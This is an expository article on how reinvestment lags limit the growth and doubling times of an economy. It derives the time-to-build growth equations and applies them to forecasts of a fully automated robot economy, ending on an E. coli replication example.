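# Reinvestment Lags and the Limits They Set on Economic Doubling Times

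## How reinvested output compounds, and where delay enters

An economy grows by reinvestment when it uses part of its output to make more capital, which is the equipment and infrastructure used in production, such as factories, machines, power lines and robots. New capital raises output, part of the larger output becomes more capital, and the process repeats. Each round takes time. A factory, for example, takes months or years to build and makes nothing until it opens. The reinvestment lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce.

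The mathematics comes from growth theory and predates the current interest in AI, but AI forecasts have made it more important. World output now takes about twenty years to double, so a construction time of one year is only a small correction. Several forecasters calculate that an economy in which machines did all the work, including building more machines, could double in about a year, which would be as long as the construction time.

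### A stock of robots that builds robots

Suppose that each of 1,000 robots can build one robot a year if it does nothing else. "Build" covers every step from mining the ore to assembling the arm. No single machine will probably do all of that. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robotics could expand, describes a large array of machines in many factories that make parts for one another and can copy themselves only as a whole. For counting purposes, we can still speak of robots that build robots.

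The 1,000 robots are the capital, and their output is worth 1,000 robots a year. If half of the robots make food and houses for people and the other half make robots, the owners save half of their output. Saving here means the share of output that goes into new capital instead of consumption. The owners add 500 robots in the first year, or somewhat more if the new ones start producing before the year ends. Some of the old robots also wear out, which is called depreciation. If a tenth of the stock fails each year, about 100 of the 500 new robots only replace the ones that failed.

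The same bookkeeping applies to real robots, although people still do much of the work of building them. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations. A 9% rise is about 410,000 robots, so roughly 190,000 of the new robots replaced retired ones.

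A stock that keeps growing by the same percentage grows exponentially. The growth rate g is the continuous version of that percentage: in t years the stock multiplies by e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. A rise of 9% over a year corresponds to g = 0.086. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and for the industrial robots that comes to eight years. (The federation also reports that the number more than doubled in seven years, so 2025 was a slightly slow year by recent standards.)

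### Growth without a lag

In the simplest growth model, output is proportional to capital. Write K for the stock of capital and A for the output of each unit of capital per year, so that output is Y = AK. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economic literature, interpret A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If owners save a share s of output, and a share δ of the stock wears out each year, the stock changes at the rate

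dK/dt = sAK − δK.

The product sA is the reinvestment rate, a: the new capital that each unit of working capital funds per year. Both terms on the right are proportional to K, so the solution is exponential,

K(t) = K(0) · e^((a − δ)t),

and the growth rate is g = a − δ. With no depreciation it is simply a.

For the 1,000 robots, A is 1 and s is 0.5, which gives a = 0.5 per year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. Depreciation of 10% a year, a reasonable figure for machines, lengthens that to 1.7 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of Damon Binder's series on a fully automated economy, puts typical depreciation in US data at 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures.

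Consumption slows growth by lowering s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which automated factories could double their number in two years if they all built factories, but only three-quarters of them do. A hundred factories then become 175 in two years instead of 200, because 75 of them build another 75 while the other 25 make other goods.

Without depreciation, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the reinvestment rate a, so a tenfold increase in a cuts the doubling time to a tenth.

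| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Stock after one year, starting from 1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 17 months |
| 5 | 148 | 51 days |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 5 days |

With depreciation, a tenfold increase in a raises the growth rate by a little more than tenfold. For example, with δ = 0.1, raising a from 0.5 to 5 raises the growth rate from 0.4 to 4.9, about twelvefold.

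The saving share cannot exceed one, so most of any large increase in a has to come from A, meaning machines that are easier to make or work faster. Forethought uses the same relation. With constant technology, the robots' growth rate is constant, and that rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make.

Forethought also roughly estimates A from American manufacturing, which adds about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its physical capital. At that rate, capital takes about two years to produce its own value, which Forethought uses as a naive first guess at the doubling time. The no-lag formula gives 1.4 years at the same rate. The two figures differ because they make different assumptions about when new capital starts to work. The formula assumes that every new machine adds to output from the moment it exists, whereas the two-year figure counts only what the original machines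 make.

The equation assumes that a robot joins the workforce the instant somebody pays for it. This becomes absurd at the bottom of the table, where an economy full of robot factories can double in five days, even though nobody can build a robot factory that quickly.

### Why full automation makes this model relevant

For today's economy Y = AK is a poor description, since machines need people to run them. A more usual formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take as one of their starting points, is

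Y = B · L^0.7 · K^0.3,

where L is labour and B measures productivity. Double the capital while the workforce stays the same, and output rises by only 23%. Output per unit of capital therefore falls as capital piles up, until saving does no more than replace what wears out. As Trammell and Korinek put it, capital accumulates with output and labour does not, and the scarcer of the two holds output back. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

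The shortage of workers also gives people less reason to reinvest, since more factories would be of little use with nobody to staff them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital.

AI and robots that could do all human work at a reasonable cost would remove this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu call an input "accumulable" if reinvested output can increase its stock. Machines are accumulable already, and full automation would make labour accumulable too. In their model investors split their spending between AI workers and other capital, and in the long run growth is fastest when 70% goes to AI workers, matching labour's exponent in the formula. The two stocks then grow in a fixed ratio. If L is always k times K, the formula becomes

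Y = B · (kK)^0.7 · K^0.3 = (B · k^0.7) · K,

so output is again proportional to capital, and the bracket plays the part of A. The idea has been around for some time. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out an early model in which machines take over human jobs. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, growth in that model goes from 4.3% a year to something on the order of 40%.

Output is exactly proportional to capital only if investment can multiply every input, and it cannot multiply land. Trammell and Korinek consider a fixed input with a 5% share in production. Accumulation alone then cannot sustain exponential growth forever, which also requires technological progress. But the drag builds slowly. Ten doublings of every other input (a thousandfold expansion) lower output per unit of capital by just under 30%. Y = AK is therefore a decent approximation over the range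 that matters in most arguments about automation.

Those arguments are usually about "explosive growth", which Erdil and Besiroglu define as annual world output, adjusted for inflation, rising more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes a recovery from a disaster. Sustained growth of 30% a year means g = 0.26 and a doubling time of 2.6 years. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, a pace that doubles output in about twenty years, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News, in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). With no lag, the robot economy with a = 0.5 would easily exceed the 30% threshold, even after depreciation.

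### Recurring lags and one-off delays

A real robot economy would have a reinvestment lag, the time between committing resources and getting the first useful output from them. If the owners decided to expand, mines and smelters would have to supply the metal, and other plants would have to turn it into motors, frames and chips. Ships and trucks would carry the parts to a site where a building might still be going up. The equipment would then have to be installed and commissioned, which means testing and adjusting it until the plant runs normally. Until then, the plant would be work in progress, capital that its owners have already paid for but that produces nothing.

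In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers average lags of several weeks to months reasonable for commodities and equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive.

This wait matters for growth because every generation of capital goes through it before it can fund the next. Robots ordered today start work after the lag, and only then can their output pay for more robots, which are subject to the same lag.

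A one-off postponement, by contrast, leaves the growth rate g unchanged. Suppose that regulation or slow adoption of new technology delays the first robots by D years, after which growth proceeds as it would have done. The stock at time t is then K(0) · e^(g(t − D)). The delayed economy reaches every milestone D years late, and at any given date it is smaller than the economy without the delay by the constant factor e^(gD). Binder applies the same arithmetic to rival states. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The ratio would still be four a decade later if both economies kept doubling every year.

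A lag can also lower the growth rate itself, say from 0.7 to 0.5 per year. The economy is then about 7 times smaller after ten years than it would have been without the lag, and 55 times smaller after twenty. The ratio keeps widening as long as growth lasts.

Binder uses this distinction to argue that the slow spread of AI through the economy might delay rapid growth but would not stop it. Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible next to the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This seems right for growth that sustains itself once it has begun. It would be wrong if automation brought only what economists call a level effect, a single rise in output with no lasting change in the growth rate, because the time the rise took would then determine whether growth was ever explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in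 world output spread evenly over 80 years, which is growth of about 12% a year, well short of the threshold for explosive growth.

It is less obvious why the recurring lag should do lasting harm if any number of projects can run at once. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that the long lead times in chip production would hold back everything else, and doubted that heavier spending could make up for them. The author thought that expanding production in the sector could compensate. This view has some merit. If a factory takes two years to build and ten new factories are too few, the builders can start a hundred, and all hundred will open in two years, just as the ten would have.

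## The growth equation with a fixed lag

A reinvestment lag lowers the growth rate even if nothing limits the number of projects that can run at the same time. If every factory takes two years to build, the factories that open today were paid for out of earnings from two years ago. A growing economy had fewer factories earning then, so owners could afford to start fewer new ones than they can now. The same is true in every round of reinvestment.

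### Deriving the growth rate

Let K(t) stand for working capital, the capital that is producing at time t, leaving out whatever is still under construction. As before, each unit of it funds a units of new capital per year. Suppose that every project takes exactly τ years. The capital that starts work at time t is then the capital that owners paid for at time t − τ, when the working stock was K(t − τ). If nothing wears out, the working stock grows at the rate

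K′(t) = a · K(t − τ).

Mathematicians call this a delay differential equation, because the rate of change depends on the state at an earlier time.

To find the rate of steady growth, put K = e^(gt) into the equation. The left side becomes g · e^(gt) and the right side a · e^(g(t − τ)). Dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

g = a · e^(−gτ).

This is the characteristic equation, the condition that the growth rate g must meet for steady exponential growth to solve the model. Without a lag it would be g = a. The extra factor, e^(−gτ), is the working stock of τ years ago as a fraction of today's. If an economy doubles every year and the lag is one year, the investment behind today's new capital was made when the stock was half its present size, so new capital arrives at half the rate that the no-lag model predicts. This fraction shrinks as growth speeds up, so an increase in a raises g by less than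 it would without a lag.

The unknown g appears on both sides, but a small rearrangement isolates it. Multiplying both sides by τ · e^(gτ) gives

gτ · e^(gτ) = aτ.

The Lambert W function returns w when given w · e^w. (W(1), for example, is 0.567, because 0.567 times e^0.567 is 1.) Hence gτ = W(aτ), and

g = W(aτ)/τ.

For a lag of one year, the formula gives these results:

| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time with the lag | Doubling time without it | Working stock a year ago, as a share of today's |
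|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 70% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 15 months | 8 months | 57% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 10 months | 4 months | 43% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 145 days | 25 days | 17% |
| 100 | 3.39 | 75 days | 2.5 days | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 48 days | 6 hours | 0.5% |

In the top row, the lag adds seven months to the doubling time. In the bottom row, it accounts for nearly all of the doubling time. Between a = 1 and a = 1,000, the reinvestment rate rises a thousandfold but the growth rate rises only about ninefold. The growth rate never stops rising, though, which matters for whether the lag should be called a ceiling.

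An economy can double in 48 days even though every machine takes a year to build, because the machines that arrive during those 48 days were ordered about a year earlier. At a = 1,000, each working unit orders almost three new ones a day. The stock a year ago was only 1/190 of today's, but at that rate it could order enough machines in 48 days to double today's stock.

The capital that the no-lag model would already have put to work is still under construction. All capital that will start work within the next τ years is being built now, so work in progress equals K(t + τ) − K(t), or e^(gτ) − 1 times the working stock. This multiple is 0.76 at a = 1 and 28 at a = 100.

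The table also works for other lags, because growth per lag, gτ, depends only on the product aτ. If the 1,000 robots that save half their output, for which a is 0.5, have a lag of two years, then aτ = 1 and gτ = 0.567, so g = 0.28 per year. The robots then double in 2.4 years, compared with 1.4 without a lag. A two-year lag is realistic for present-day plants. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical survey, cites Koeva's estimate from company data that installing a facility takes about two years on average.

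### Growth in rounds

The exponential solution describes an economy that has been growing steadily for a long time. To see how growth starts, we can solve the equation one lag period at a time. Suppose that a is 1, the lag is one year, and the owners of one unit of capital (a thousand robots, say) first reinvest at time 0.

No new capital arrives in the first year, so the stock stays at 1. Because the stock was constant, the capital paid for that year arrives at a steady rate of 1 per year during the second year, and the stock rises in a straight line to 2.

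Arrivals in the third year date from the second, when the stock rose from 1 to 2, so the rate of arrival rises from 1 to 2 per year. If u is the time in years since the third year began, the stock is 2 + u + u²/2, which reaches 3.5 at the end of the year. The same expression gives the rate of arrival in the fourth year, with u measured from the start of that year. Integrating it over the year gives 2 + 1/2 + 1/6, or about 2.67, which brings the stock to about 6.17. In every later year, the rate of arrival also equals the stock one year earlier.

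| End of year | Stock with a one-year lag | Growth during the year | Stock with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 75% | 20 |
| 4 | 6.17 | 76.2% | 55 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 76.4% | 148 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 76.3% | 403 |

By the sixth year the economy is growing by 76.3% a year, which is what g = 0.567 implies.

The yearly calculations add up to a general formula,

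K(t) = 1 + a(t − τ) + a²(t − 2τ)²/2 + a³(t − 3τ)³/6 + …,

in which one stops at the last term whose bracket is still positive. Each term counts one generation of machines. The 1 is the original stock, the next term is the machines that it paid for, the third is the machines that those paid for, and so on. No member of the nth generation can start work before n lags have passed. If τ is zero, the formula becomes 1 + at + (at)²/2 + (at)³/6 + …, which is the series for e^(at), and every generation is present from the first instant. This explains most of the gap in the last row of the table. More than half of the 403 units in the no-lag economy belong to the sixth generation or later ones, and the economy with the lag has yet to receive a single machine of the sixth.

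### Echoes of the starting conditions

The stock grew by 0%, then 100%, then 75%, before its growth came close to the long-run rate. These fluctuations come from the other solutions of the characteristic equation.

Only one solution of g = a · e^(−gτ) is a real number. It cannot be negative, because the right side is always positive. As g increases from zero, the left side rises from 0 while the right side falls from a, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of g. That value is less than a, because at g = a the right side is already less than a.

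The equation also has infinitely many complex solutions μ + iν, where i is the square root of −1. Each represents an oscillation that repeats every 2π/ν years and whose size changes in proportion to e^(μt). Every oscillation dies away relative to the growing trend because μ is always less than the real solution. The absolute value of μ + iν equals a · e^(−μτ) and is larger than μ whenever ν is not zero, so μ is less than a · e^(−μτ). The left side of the equation is therefore still below the right side at μ, which means μ lies below the real solution, where the two sides meet. Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016), in *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, prove the same result for a wider class of models in which owners can spread spending over the construction period.

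These oscillations are often called echoes, after the title of Collard, Licandro and Puch (2006), *Time-to-Build Echoes*. An irregularity in investment, such as a sudden start, causes an irregularity in arrivals one lag later. That changes how much the owners can invest, so a smaller and smoother irregularity follows after another lag.

With a = 1 and a lag of one year, the most persistent echo repeats about every 17 months, and its size relative to the trend falls to 12% of its initial value after a year. The figure is 36% for a = 10 and 57% for a = 100, so echoes last longer when capital pays for itself quickly. If the owners in the example had a reinvestment rate of 10, their stock would multiply by 11 in the second year and then by 6.5, 5.6, 5.6 and 5.7 in the following years, approaching the long-run factor of 5.73. Once aτ exceeds about 4.7, the most persistent echo grows in absolute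 terms, but more slowly than the trend.

The echoes fade, but the starting conditions permanently change the level of the stock. In the example with a = 1, the stock ends up following 0.638 · e^(0.567t). An economy that also had one unit of working capital at time 0, but had been reinvesting steadily before then, would follow e^(0.567t). The economy in the example stays 36% below that path, or nine and a half months behind it, because it started with an empty pipeline. This one-off delay does not change the growth rate.

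A machine that will start work in u years counts as e^(−gu) of a working machine toward the long-run level. Fabbri and colleagues use a discounted sum of this kind, which they call "equivalent capital", to summarize the whole history of investment in one number.

### Adding depreciation

Suppose now that a share δ of the working stock wears out each year, while machines under construction do not wear at all. The equation becomes

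K′(t) = a · K(t − τ) − δ · K(t),

and steady growth requires g + δ = a · e^(−gτ). Multiplying both sides by τ · e^((g + δ)τ) puts this into the Lambert form, with (g + δ)τ in the role of w:

g = W(aτ · e^(δτ))/τ − δ.

With a = 0.5 and a one-year lag, depreciation of 10% a year lowers g from 0.35 to 0.28. The drop is smaller than 0.10 because slower growth means the stock one lag ago, which determines today's arrivals, was larger relative to today's stock, and this partly offsets the loss. For small δ the growth rate falls by about δ/(1 + gτ), so depreciation lowers growth less in economies that grow a lot within one lag. At a = 10, the same depreciation lowers g by less than 0.04.

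The lag alone cannot turn growth into decline. When g is zero, the factor e^(−gτ) is 1 for any lag, and the condition reduces to a = δ. An economy with a fixed saving share therefore grows if a exceeds δ and shrinks if a is less than δ, as it would without a lag.

A lag can, however, reduce an economy's growth below 30% a year, the threshold Erdil and Besiroglu use to define explosive growth. With a two-year lag and 10% depreciation, the robots with a = 0.5 grow at a rate of 0.22, or 25% a year, and double every 3.1 years.

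Some models treat depreciation differently. Varszegi, in *On the convergence and the steady state in a delayed Solow model*, distinguishes wear on all existing capital, finished or not, from wear on working capital only. Fabbri and colleagues include only wear on working capital, but they count capital from when owners pay for it and treat the stock of one lag ago as the part in use. Output and wear then both depend on K(t − τ), so a − δ replaces a in the original formula. For a = 0.5 and a lag of one year, this gives a growth rate of 0.30, compared with 0.28 from the equation above. The choice makes little difference at such values, but it can explain small mismatches between published figures.

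### From business cycles to growth theory

Economists first wrote down equations of this type to explain why economies fluctuate. The idea that capital takes time to build is older, and Fabbri and colleagues trace it to Jevons in 1871. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki was the first to connect this delay with fluctuations of the whole economy. He published the theory in Polish in 1933, and it reached a wide readership with Kalecki (1935), *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*.

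The same issue of the journal *Econometrica* carried a review of business-cycle theories, Tinbergen (1935), *Annual Survey*, which lays out the model's equations. Firms order machines, and deliveries equal the orders of one lag earlier. The capital stock grows by deliveries minus a constant amount of replacement. The activity of the machine-building industry depends on all the orders still unfilled, which amount to the work in progress. New orders then follow the rule

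orders = constant + m · (current output of machines) − n · (capital stock),

where m and n are positive numbers. High activity means high profits, which encourage firms to order more. A large existing stock spreads those profits over more machines and discourages them.

The minus sign in front of n produces the cycles. In the reinvestment equation, more capital leads to more investment and the lag only slows growth, whereas in Kalecki's model more capital eventually leads to less investment and the lag makes firms react too late. When a boom has left the economy with many machines, firms cut their orders, but machines already ordered keep arriving for another full lag. The capital stock overshoots, and the slump that follows goes too far for the same reason. Tinbergen notes that the oscillation disappears if one removes either the lag or the effect of the capital stock on orders, and doubts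 whether that effect is as strong in reality as the model requires.

With constants that Kalecki considered realistic, each cycle lasts ten years, about the length of the business cycles the theory was meant to explain. The cycles repeat forever at the same strength because Kalecki chose a solution with no damping.

Ragnar Frisch and Harald Holme examined this choice in a 1935 paper on the equation's solutions (reprinted in the first volume of the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki*, 1990). They calculated how the length and damping of the cycle change with the lag, for m = 0.95 and n = 0.121. At those values, a lag of about seven months produces a ten-year cycle that neither grows nor fades. Frisch objected that the damping is very sensitive to the data, so slightly different constants would give a cycle that dies out or explodes. The length of the cycle is less sensitive.

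Later economists added the lag to models in which people choose how much to save. Asea and Zak did this in 1999, in a model where capital has diminishing returns and reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth. Collard and colleagues corrected the condition for optimal saving in that model. Resources saved today produce nothing until one lag has passed, so a planner has to compare consumption today with consumption one lag ahead. People who want steady consumption adjust their saving to offset the uneven arrival of capital, which dampens the cycles.

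In a simulated economy that has just lost 5% of its capital, a lag of 2 periods makes almost no difference to the recovery. With a lag of 20 periods, investment rises at first, falls to 6% below its normal level around the time the first replacements come into use, and then rises again. The 20-period lag also leaves the economy with about half as much capital in the long run.

Varszegi reaches a similar conclusion about cycles in a model with diminishing returns and a fixed saving share. For realistic parameter values, the lag produces no lasting oscillation and slows the economy's approach to its long-run level by only 1–2%. Today's construction lags therefore have little effect on today's slow-growing economies.

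Bambi (2008), *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, introduced the version that matters for an automated economy by adding a fixed lag to the Y = AK model. "Endogenous" growth arises within a model from reinvestment, instead of from technical progress that the model takes as given. The paper proves that the economy has a single path of steady growth and approaches it through oscillations. Bambi, Fabbri and Gozzi (2012), *Optimal policy and consumption smoothing effects in the time-to-build AK model*, worked out the best saving decision at each moment given the current state of the economy. This is hard because the state includes the whole pipeline of unfinished projects, which no finite list of numbers can describe completely. The 2025 survey by Fabbri and colleagues collects the mathematics for such problems.

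### Saving when returns arrive late

So far the saving share has been fixed. If people choose it, the lag has a second effect, because it makes saving less rewarding.

Write A for the yearly output of a unit of capital after subtracting what it takes to replace worn-out machines, and r for the interest rate, which is also the return on saving. Someone who invests one unit of output today gets nothing for τ years and then A per year indefinitely. Discounted at the rate r, that income is worth (A/r) · e^(−rτ) today. If this were more than one, everybody would borrow in order to invest, and if it were less, nobody would invest at all. It must therefore equal one, which means that

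r = A · e^(−rτ).

This is the characteristic equation with A in place of a. The return on saving therefore equals the growth rate of an economy that reinvests all its output. Fabbri and colleagues give both interpretations of the root.

How fast people want their consumption to grow depends on two further numbers. One is ρ, the rate at which they discount future well-being, a measure of impatience. The other is σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about σ%. If consumption grows at the rate g, the value today of one more unit of future consumption falls by ρ + σg for every year that it lies ahead. People gain from shifting consumption into the future as long as that rate is below the return r, and they stop when the two are equal. So

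g = (r − ρ)/σ.

Bambi and colleagues derive the same formula and calculate growth rates for an economy with A = 0.077, ρ = 0.017 and σ = 2, which would grow by 3% a year without a lag. The Lambert formula for r reproduces their results. The saving shares in the last column follow from the condition that saving funds the growth, g = sA · e^(−gτ).

| Lag | Return r | Growth rate | Share of net output saved |
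|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 3.0% | 39% |
| 2 years | 6.7% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 3 years | 6.4% | 2.3% | 32% |
| 4 years | 6.0% | 2.2% | 31% |
| 5 years | 5.8% | 2.0% | 29% |

A five-year lag thus reduces this economy's growth by almost a third, mostly because people respond to the lower return by saving less. If they had gone on saving 39% of net output, growth would have fallen only to 2.6%. The drop in saving lowers it by another 0.6 percentage points.

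The special case σ = 1, in which growth is simply r − ρ, appears in Bambi (2015), *Time-to-build and the Capital Structure*. (The characteristic equation printed there for an economy with one capital good has the wrong sign in its exponent. The paper's own conditions for optimal saving lead to the form used here.)

When people choose how much to save, a long enough lag can end growth, which it could not do at a fixed saving share. Growth requires the return r to exceed ρ, the rate at which savers discount the future. With A = 0.077 and ρ = 5% a year, any lag above 8.6 years lowers the return below 5%, and people no longer save enough for the economy to grow.

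Bambi and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of starting conditions in this model, consumption follows a smooth exponential path from the start, while investment and the capital stock fluctuate around their trends. After a shock, these echoes shrink by more than 80% in a year if the lag is two years, and by about 40% if it is five.

In a fast-growing automated economy, growth depends heavily on σ. With A = 10, a lag of one year, and ρ still at 0.017, the return r is 1.75, so full reinvestment would double the economy in 145 days. With σ = 2, people would save only about 20% of net output, compared with 50% without the lag, and doubling would take almost ten months. With σ = 1, they would save 97%, and the economy would grow nearly as fast as the lag permits. Economists often use values between 1 and 2 for ordinary households, but nobody has observed how people save when the return is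 175% a year.

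## In what sense a lag is a ceiling

A lag alone doesn't set a maximum growth rate, because growth keeps speeding up as the reinvestment rate rises. Construction times put a ceiling on growth, however many projects run side by side, only if there is a second limit. That limit could be finite output per unit of capital, or a limit on how many copies of itself each unit can produce before it wears out. If neither holds, growth can exceed any given rate, although the lag means that each further gain requires a very large increase in reinvestment.

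### More projects need more output

The growth equation already allows any number of projects to run at once. An economy a thousand times larger starts a thousand times as many projects, but it also needs a thousand times as much new capital to double, so it grows at the same rate.

In *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate*, a theoretical study of bacteria, Pugatch and Bar-on (2018) argue that adding production lines does not shorten the doubling time of any machine that copies itself. In an ordinary factory, a second production line doubles the number of products finished per day. If the product is another production line, the second line still doubles output, but it also doubles the number of lines the factory must make to double.

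A single firm can get around this limit by borrowing to start more projects than its earnings would pay for. The economy as a whole cannot, because the steel and machines for all its projects have to come out of its own output.

If output per unit of capital, a, is finite, the growth rate is finite even without a lag. A lag keeps the growth rate below a. Binder calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy using today's production methods, and running its factories as hard as in a national emergency, could grow at 0.79 per year if new capital started work immediately. Building more things in parallel would not raise that rate.

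### Doubling in less time than one lag

An economy can double in less time than its reinvestment lag, because a machine that has produced the inputs for one copy can usually start on the inputs for another while the first is still in transit or under construction. If each machine instead waited until one copy worked before starting the next, the number of machines would double exactly once per lag.

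The condition for doubling within one lag follows from the characteristic equation. If the doubling time equals the lag, the stock one lag ago was half of today's, so e^(−gτ) = 1/2 and gτ = 0.693. Putting both into gτ = aτ · e^(−gτ) gives

aτ = 2 · 0.693 = 1.39.

The product aτ is the number of copies that each working machine funds during one lag. When aτ is above 1.39, the economy doubles in less than one lag. Payback time is the time a unit of capital needs to produce the inputs for another. If the economy reinvests all its output, it doubles in less than one lag when the payback time is less than 72% of the lag. Depreciation raises the threshold for aτ to 1.59 if the lag is one year and capital wears out at 10% a year.

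*Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review by Jun and colleagues, derives the same equation and threshold for factories that copy themselves. (The review adds that the doubling time equals the lag everywhere below the threshold, but its equation gives that result only at the threshold itself. Below it, doubling takes longer.)

An automated economy with today's machinery would probably be below the threshold. If it grew at 0.79 per year without a lag, net of 10% annual depreciation, a one-year lag would lengthen its doubling time from 11 months to a year and a half. It would double in less than one lag only if the lag exceeded two years, and with a lag that long, it would take about two years to double.

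### What higher productivity buys

Suppose that output per unit of capital can rise without limit, because machines keep getting cheaper to make or faster at their work. Growth can then rise without limit too, but it does so slowly. Taking logarithms of g = a · e^(−gτ) and rearranging gives

gτ + ln(g) = ln(a).

A tenfold increase in a adds 2.3 to the right side. Once g is large, ln(g) changes little, so gτ accounts for most of the increase. With a one-year lag, raising a from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the growth rate only from 5.25 to 7.23 per year. For very large a, the growth rate is roughly ln(aτ)/τ, though this approximation is still about a third too high at aτ = 1,000.

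We can also ask how productive machines must be to reach a given speed. To double n times within one lag, an economy needs

aτ = 0.693 · n · 2^n.

The factor 2^n is there because the stock that paid for today's arrivals was 2^n times smaller than today's. For a one-year lag, the formula gives these requirements:

| Doubling time | Copies each machine must fund per year | Time in which it must fund one copy |
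|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 9 months |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 9 weeks |
| 3 months | 44 | 8 days |
| 1 month | 34,000 | 15 minutes |
| 1 week | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 nanoseconds |

A one-year lag does not strictly rule out weekly doubling, but each machine would have to pay for a copy of itself in a fraction of a nanosecond, which no plausible machine could do. Even a very generous limit on productivity therefore makes the lag a practical ceiling on growth, and changing that limit moves the ceiling little. Raising it from a thousand copies per machine per year to a million only cuts the shortest possible doubling time from 48 days to 22.

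### A limit on copies per machine

A stricter ceiling exists if machines wear out. Let M be the lifetime multiplication, the number of copies of itself that one unit of capital can fund over its whole working life. The growth rate can then never exceed

ln(M)/τ.

To prove this, suppose that every machine works for exactly L years. The machines at work today started within the last L years, so their owners paid for them between τ and τ + L years ago. The working stock is therefore

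K(t) = a ∫ K(t − u) du, with u running from τ to τ + L.

Putting K = e^(gt) into this equation and working out the integral gives the characteristic equation

1 = a · e^(−gτ) · (1 − e^(−gL))/g.

Over its life, each machine funds M = aL copies. The economy grows only if M is greater than one, so take g to be positive. The fraction (1 − e^(−gL))/g is the integral of e^(−gs) over the L years of working life. Since e^(−gs) is less than 1 after the first instant, the fraction is less than L. If we replace it with L, the right side becomes larger, and so

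1 < aL · e^(−gτ) = M · e^(−gτ).

Hence e^(gτ) < M, and taking logarithms gives g < ln(M)/τ.

The result also holds if a constant share δ of the stock wears out each year, rather than every machine lasting a fixed time. The average machine then works for 1/δ years, so M = a/δ. The growth condition g + δ = a · e^(−gτ) gives e^(gτ) = a/(g + δ), which is again less than M.

Counting generations gives the same ceiling without assuming steady growth. One machine can fund at most M copies, and those copies can together fund at most M² more, with each generation starting work at least one lag after the previous one. With M = 10 and a one-year lag, a single machine can have at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants at work after three years, however its owners time their spending.

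For these numbers, the ceiling on the growth rate is ln(10), or 2.3 per year, so doubling takes at least 0.30 years (110 days). Growth would reach that rate only if every machine funded all ten copies the moment it started work, because copies funded later delay the next generation.

Owners could get close to this by running their machines very hard. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that equipment with moving parts wears out roughly in proportion to its output, whereas structures and pipelines mostly decay with age. If a machine wears only with use, running it ten times as fast multiplies a by ten and divides its working life by ten, which leaves M unchanged. With M = 10 and a one-year lag, the doubling times are as follows:

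| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Working life | Doubling time | Doubling time if machines never wore out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 15 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 158 days | 145 days |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 115 days | 75 days |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 110 days | 48 days |

For capital that lasts, the ceiling is too high to matter much. Robots with a = 0.5 and depreciation of 10% a year can each fund five copies. With a one-year lag, the ceiling on their growth rate is ln(5), or 1.6 per year, but they grow at only 0.28 per year. In general, ln(M)/τ is a tighter limit than W(aτ)/τ only if the working life is shorter than τ/ln(M), which is five months in the example with M = 10. For capital that never wears out, M is infinite and this ceiling disappears.

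*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a related formula for AI systems that design their successors. Ord distinguishes the generation time, the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop, from the doubling time. The doubling time equals the generation time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain per round, so a loop that quadruples its input in two seconds has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in one second. For a constant gain M and a generation time τ, this formula gives the doubling time at the ceiling. If the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time can fall toward zero while the generation time stays the same.

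### How E. coli doubles faster than it copies its chromosome

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* seems to double faster than the ceiling allows. A cell copies its chromosome before it divides. If each chromosome yields two in every round, M is 2, and the population should take at least as long to double as a cell takes to copy its chromosome and divide.

Helmstetter (2023), in *Fifty-Five Years of Research on B, C and D in Escherichia coli*, reports how long three fast-growing strains took to copy their chromosome and then divide at 37 °C. Copying took 42 minutes on average in all three, and division followed 22, 16 or 14 minutes later, depending on the strain. The whole sequence thus takes about an hour, yet *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in a rich medium, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*.

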